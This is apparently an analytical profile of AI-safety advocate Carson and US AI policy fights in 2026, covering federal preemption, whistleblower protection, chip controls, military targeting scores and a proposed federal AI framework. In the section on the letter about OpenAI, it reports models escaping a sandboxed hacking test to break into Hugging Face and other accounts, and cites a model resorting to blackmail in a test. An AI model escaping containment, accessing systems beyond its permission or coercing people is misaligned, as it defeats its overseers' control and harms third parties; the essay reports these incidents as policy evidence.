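Carson has a good case that the White House narrowed its promise on child safety. The order told Trump's advisers not to propose overriding state AI laws on child safety. The framework clearly spares only "generally applicable" laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, and it would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. Carson wrote that a state could still punish people who share such material but could not check a model's training data for it before release. He compared this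 to letting families sue an airline after a crash while forbidding anyone to test the plane before it takes off.

The airliner comparison works as an argument against leaving AI safety to lawsuits. It works less well as a defence of state regulation, because the Federal Aviation Administration certifies airliners under one national set of rules. Families can still sue under state law when a plane crashes. Carson offered the Senate a similar bargain, in which he would accept preemption if a real federal system replaced what it removed. The framework calls for national security agencies that understand the most advanced models and can consult their developers, but it does not offer Carson's bargain because it does not call for mandatory tests.

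Carson was less fair when he said the framework lacked meaningful federal protections for children. It includes a proposal that Congress require AI services to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm if minors are likely to use the services. He left this out, but quoted the framework's warning against "open-ended liability" and took it as opposition to the duty of care.

His complaint about copyright also seems inconsistent with his testimony. The framework would let courts decide whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without permission. Carson objected that this pits poorly paid artists against companies with "limitless cash". Two weeks earlier, he had told senators that courts should have been left to work out platform liability case by case. If the imbalance of money is a reason to distrust courts on copyright, he needs to explain why they would do better with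 injury claims, where families face the same imbalance.

Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation, defended the framework five days later in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (2026). He calls it a "term sheet", an outline for negotiating a deal. He writes that preemption is meant to provide consistency, not immunity, and that comparisons with Section 230 are "exactly backward". He argues that Section 230 limited liability under existing law, whereas the framework would keep existing law and stop states from inventing new duties for AI developers.

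Chilson is right about general law, since the framework says states may enforce it against AI developers. But it also says states should not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". This resembles Section 230, which protects a company from liability for what other people do with its service. If a swindler used a chatbot to defraud pensioners, a state could prosecute the swindler but could not pass a law penalising the developer for weak safeguards. The framework does not say what would happen if a victim sued the developer for ordinary negligence.

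He also argues that no company can build products that comply with fifty different legal regimes, and that the strictest state's rules could become the national standard without the rest of the country voting for them. These objections partly conflict, because if every company follows the strictest state's rules, each faces one demanding standard instead of fifty. Differing state laws do the most damage when obeying one means breaking another, which is rare with disclosure laws. Differences in definitions and deadlines still cost money, which small companies can least afford, but California's main safety duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

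The argument about consent is harder for Carson to answer, and his newspaper subscription is an example of it. He can reply that Congress can set a national standard at any time, and that state laws give it a reason to do so. But he was wrong to tell Todd that only "like three people" supported preemption. Chilson cites a letter from more than thirty organisations endorsing the framework.

### Whistleblowers

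Reporting rules depend on companies telling the truth about their models, and Carson told Todd that outsiders have "no visibility" into what the labs are doing. Employees can see what the labs are doing, but in 2024 OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI later backed down.

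In 2025, US Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, sponsored the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would forbid companies to punish current or former employees and contractors who report a problem to regulators, Congress or their own managers. It covers breaches of federal law, security flaws that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, and failures to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Someone who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and workers could not sign these rights away in an employment contract.

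The clause on dangers matters most, because much of what could go wrong with AI is not yet illegal. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine an employee who finds that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks and that its safeguards are easy to evade. The company may have broken no law, so the employee might have no protection for warning the government. They also note that the bill would not protect people who go to journalists or watchdog groups, and probably would not cover fears about highly speculative future harms.

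ARI endorsed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act when its sponsors announced it. In the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Carson said the bill would ensure that employees with firsthand knowledge of dangerous practices "aren't silenced by a fear of retaliation". ARI then joined more than 20 groups in a letter urging Congress to pass it. In MacKenzie's *Tech Policy, Civil Society Coalition Endorses AI Whistleblower Bill*, Carson called whistleblowers "an early warning alarm system" and said some companies would like to take the battery out. Both of Carson's comments are short prepared statements that don't explain how the bill would work.

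The bill would require much less of companies than testing or insurance would, since they need only refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. That helps explain its unusual support. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman whom Bullock and Arnold call the driving force behind the 2025 moratorium, sponsored the House version. ARI has nonetheless refused to trade state AI laws for it. When whistleblowers wrote to Congress during the fight over the defence bill, ARI publicised their argument, in MacKenzie's *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption*, that states should not lose their AI laws in exchange for federal whistleblower protection. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the next defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

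## War, China and whether AI can be restrained, May to December 2026

Carson's proposals to Congress assume that governments can still control how AI develops. He defended that assumption in an interview that the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* released on 31 May 2026. According to the episode's description, he based his argument on a precedent from genetics and on the supply of computer chips.

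### The Asilomar precedent

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous bacteria. Scientists observed the pause for about seven months. In February 1975, around 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and still banned a few of the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then loosened them when the feared accidents did not happen.

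This history is a better argument for Carson's programme than for a ban on advanced AI, since the scientists stopped briefly and then resumed work under rules. But much of their research depended on public grants, which a government agency could withhold, whereas the frontier labs have private money and rivals who would gain if they stopped.

AI researchers have since made a similar appeal. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Berg's group had asked colleagues to stop work at once, but the petitioners asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI down if it begins to advance beyond human control.

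### Chips and China

In one respect, AI should be easier to control than genetics was. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, whereas a biologist in 1974 needed only a reasonably good laboratory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the best chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the limits several times.

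Carson supports those restrictions. According to the host's summary of his November 2025 interview with The Road to Accountable AI, he said export controls were important for keeping the West's advantage in computing power. He also wanted the law to cover both how companies design models and how people use them.

Export controls slow Chinese developers but leave American ones free to go as fast as they like. They help restrain AI only if the United States uses its lead over China to take more care, so Carson's argument needs domestic rules as well as chip controls.

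Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, took the opposing view in February. In *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation*, Liccardo (2026) wrote that "no amount of regulation will stop AI development" and that slowing down would let China write the rules for the next century. He was arguing against a proposed moratorium on building data centres, but he also rejected an "all-gas approach". He and Carson may therefore disagree more about how much delay America can risk than about particular rules.

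China is close enough to the United States in AI for that to matter. Its best models are some months behind the best American ones, and many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In December 2026 The Rundown AI reported, in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten Amazon's new model on two coding tests. Axios reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in July that China was getting help from American chips and from distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one.

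Models that people have already downloaded can no longer be contained, because nobody can recall the files. Carson's claim is more plausible for stronger models that no one has built yet, though chip controls would mostly just delay them. ARI concedes in its August framework that more efficient methods may eventually let developers match today's best models with less computing power.

With a lead of some months, America would lose little by testing models for a few weeks before deployment, but it could lose the lead by pausing for a year unless China paused too. Carson's side therefore has a reason to want some cooperation with Beijing. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed it, according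 to the group's *Statements*.

### A score of 0.73

*Machine Learning Street Talk* called its episode "When AI Decides You're a Target". The title refers to software that estimates how likely it is that a given person is an enemy fighter. According to the episode's description, the host raised the example of someone with a score of 0.73. (A machine-written summary on the website Traeai attributes the example to Carson and sets it in Gaza.)

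If such scores are accurate, about 27 of every 100 people who score 0.73 are not combatants. An army that attacked everyone scoring 0.73 or more would be wrong about a smaller share of them, because many would score higher. Whoever sets the cut-off decides how many innocent people the army will accept as targets to miss fewer fighters. The law of war limits that choice, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

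The scores may also be wrong. The best-known comparison is Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to identify militants in Gaza and that reportedly made mistakes 10 percent of the time. Brianna Rosen, a scholar of military AI, told Responsible Statecraft that the true error rate could be much higher, depending on whom Israel counts as a militant. If the definition is too broad, the software can apply it correctly and still label civilians as militants.

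According to Traeai's summary, Carson responded by stressing that people have an irreplaceable role in war and warning against treating AI systems as if they were human. This fits what he told The Road to Accountable AI in November 2025, when he said that AI would shorten the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, but would not change the human nature of war. He also criticised the American military for looking for technical solutions to human problems.

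On this view, a person remains responsible for each strike, but the view doesn't specify which person. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Democracy Now! that a human selects the target when using a decision-support system, while an autonomous weapon selects it automatically. The distinction means little if an officer has seconds to approve each name and sees only a number. The commander who set the cut-off and the officials who bought the system knowing its error rate had more time to think. If a human must approve each strike, the person with the least control over the outcome could get the blame.

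### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Carson does not oppose military use of AI, but he worries about who builds the systems and who checks them. He told The Digital Executive that national security is "one of the great applications for AI" and that the military is "obsessed" with it. In March he and Chuck Todd discussed Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI that called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 and is now in the Pentagon's systems. According to the description of The Chuck Toddcast episode, they argued that letting private companies roll out AI without guardrails is an enormous risk.

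Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raises the opposite problem, because the company wanted limits and the government refused them. A speaker on a Hoover Institution podcast said a newly confirmed official reviewed the Pentagon's contracts and decided the department should accept AI only for "all lawful use". At the time, Anthropic had the only large language model available on classified systems. The company gave up many of its restrictions but kept two, against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

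Carson discussed the clash with *The Politics Guys* in July. The listing by Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the topic but not which side he took, and his general views could support either. He fears that private companies have too much power over military technology, so he might not want one of them to decide what the armed forces may do. But he also wants guardrails, and no statute specifically imposed the two that Anthropic was defending. The position most consistent with the rest of his programme is that Congress should write such limits itself. Anthropic is also the largest known donor to his political network, which gives him an interest in the dispute.

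In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

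### The letter about OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking abilities and had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 28 July, the company added that the models had compromised accounts on other companies' platforms in the process, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

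Two days later, Carson and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led a letter to President Trump, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published with 15 signatures. "We could not have asked for a clearer warning shot," they wrote. They wanted the administration to investigate, with help from independent auditors, how the breach happened and whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, and then write clear rules for testing and releasing advanced models. Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, but the signatories said the government had still not published a process for judging whether a model was safe.

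The letter is the strongest warning about AI behaviour that Carson signed in this period. In it, he warned that AI models can act in ways their developers do not intend. Loss of control had not come up in his December 2025 interview with The Digital Executive. The incident supports the letter's claim, but it is weaker evidence that the models had aims of their own, because OpenAI was testing them on hacking and they pursued that task by unauthorised means. The signatories credited OpenAI with reporting the breach diligently. Despite Carson's ties to Anthropic, they also cited two of its models, one for its hacking abilities and another for resorting to blackmail in a controlled test.

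METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reviewed the incident in the following weeks. On 31 August, OpenAI answered questions from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Casar (2026) replied that the answers revealed "improper sandboxing", meaning that the test environment was not properly sealed, and were insufficient because OpenAI had not released its logs.

The companies later accepted some of the letter's proposals, but only voluntarily. Six technology executives signed an agreement with Trump to work with "independent auditors" and prevent their systems from hacking in unintended ways (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*). One was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes Carson's network.

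### ARI's August framework

On 10 August ARI published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its plan for a federal law. Carson is not among its listed authors, but he contributed a statement to ARI's press release, *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, by Rocco. He compared AI companies with carmakers, banks and drug companies, all of which, he said, have "clear rules set by the federal government".

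The framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation covers only developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Each would have to publish a plan for five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
- hacking;
- automated AI research;
- large-scale manipulation;
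- autonomy, which includes misaligned AI and loss of control.

A regulator would set minimum standards for these plans and update them regularly, without lowering the level of protection. The rules would apply to models that companies use internally as well as those they release. In March Carson had talked mainly about stopping dangerous releases. That would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

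The framework also covers who would check the auditors, a question his Senate testimony left open. Government examiners would do all the work at first, much as Federal Reserve staff continuously supervise the largest banks. Private auditors could take over some of it once the regulator certified that enough good ones existed. Companies would pay them through a fund controlled by the regulator, and no auditor could depend too heavily on one client. These rules would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. They would not guarantee strict supervision, since the Federal Reserve admitted that its own examiners had failed to act forcefully enough before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023.

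ARI's framework is stricter on legal immunity than Carson had been. He had suggested to senators that companies submitting to outside review should get a safe harbour. Under the framework, passing an examination "never" gives a developer immunity or even a presumption in its favour. That removes one incentive to cooperate, but ARI no longer needs it because examination would be compulsory. The framework also leaves out Carson's proposal for compulsory insurance.

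Officials could also order a company to stop developing or using a dangerous model. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. This power would work better against a danger that officials can foresee than against a misaligned model that behaves normally while people are watching.

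ARI would address that problem by requiring companies to tell the government confidentially, every quarter, how much of their AI research was automated and how closely people were checking it. Companies would also have to report any major change within four business days. ARI modelled this on the reports that listed companies file for investors. It reasons that if AI speeds up its own development, AI capabilities could advance faster than the regulator's standards.

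Two provisions reflect Carson's complaint about Section 230. States could pass stricter laws than the federal one, and the system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date prevents a mistake from becoming permanent, but it also means the industry could end the system just by blocking the renewal vote, and Carson believes companies are good at blocking votes.

### A slowdown and the bills in Congress

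In September Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that AI development needs to slow down, ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) responded on the day they called for a slowdown. The headline of its response was about their promise to accept independent evaluators, and ARI urged the government to make such voluntary steps enforceable. Carson's article that month, *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down*, took its title from the labs' warning.

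Under ARI's framework, if a company and its regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, development or deployment should halt until they settle the matter. A lab that met the standards could still go as fast as it liked, so this falls short of a general slowdown.

In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a federal framework that would have barred states for three years from regulating models before deployment. In his clearest statement on a particular bill, Carson objected that it took the existing floor on state legislation and "turns it into a federal ceiling", according to MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*. ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI then organised a letter against preemption from more than 200 state lawmakers. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan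 cosponsored. It would require independent audits and incident reports under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

By December the debate had moved towards Carson's views. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. ARI had said in August that its position on any bill would depend on the exact wording, but its framework suggests how Carson might judge these proposals.

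Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it doesn't meet ARI's first requirement. In September ARI had joined more than two dozen groups and individuals in telling the Senate not to pass a framework without such standards. The SAFE AI Act comes closer, since it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further than ARI in one respect, by requiring government approval before a company releases an advanced model.

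ARI also criticised a draft bill from Anthropic. ARI says it raised concerns in October about the bill's safety standards, compliance checks and preemption of state laws. Shortly before publishing its framework, ARI wrote in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around" its own safety commitments. ARI's criticism of the bill is better evidence of independence than Carson's assurances to Todd, because ARI was opposing his largest known donor on the law that matters most to both of them.

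### A possible run for president

Politico reported on 13 November that Carson was likely to run for president. It described him as a "blue dog", a term for conservative Democrats, and said like-minded donor groups were pushing him to run, according to Political Wire. The midterm elections had just encouraged advocates of AI safety, because many Democrats had won while campaigning against data centres and big technology companies. Those victories show that voters distrust the industry, but they are weaker evidence that voters would choose a president because of worries about AI-designed pathogens or losing control of AI.

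Carson does not appear to have announced a campaign by early December. An article about his candidacy in The Tulsa Collegian, the University of Tulsa's student newspaper, is satire. Jon Ossoff and Pete Buttigieg stood out as potential Democratic candidates when Carson and Todd talked about 2028 in March, according to the chapter list of The Chuck Toddcast. If Carson runs, he will have to keep his campaign separate from the super PACs he helped create.
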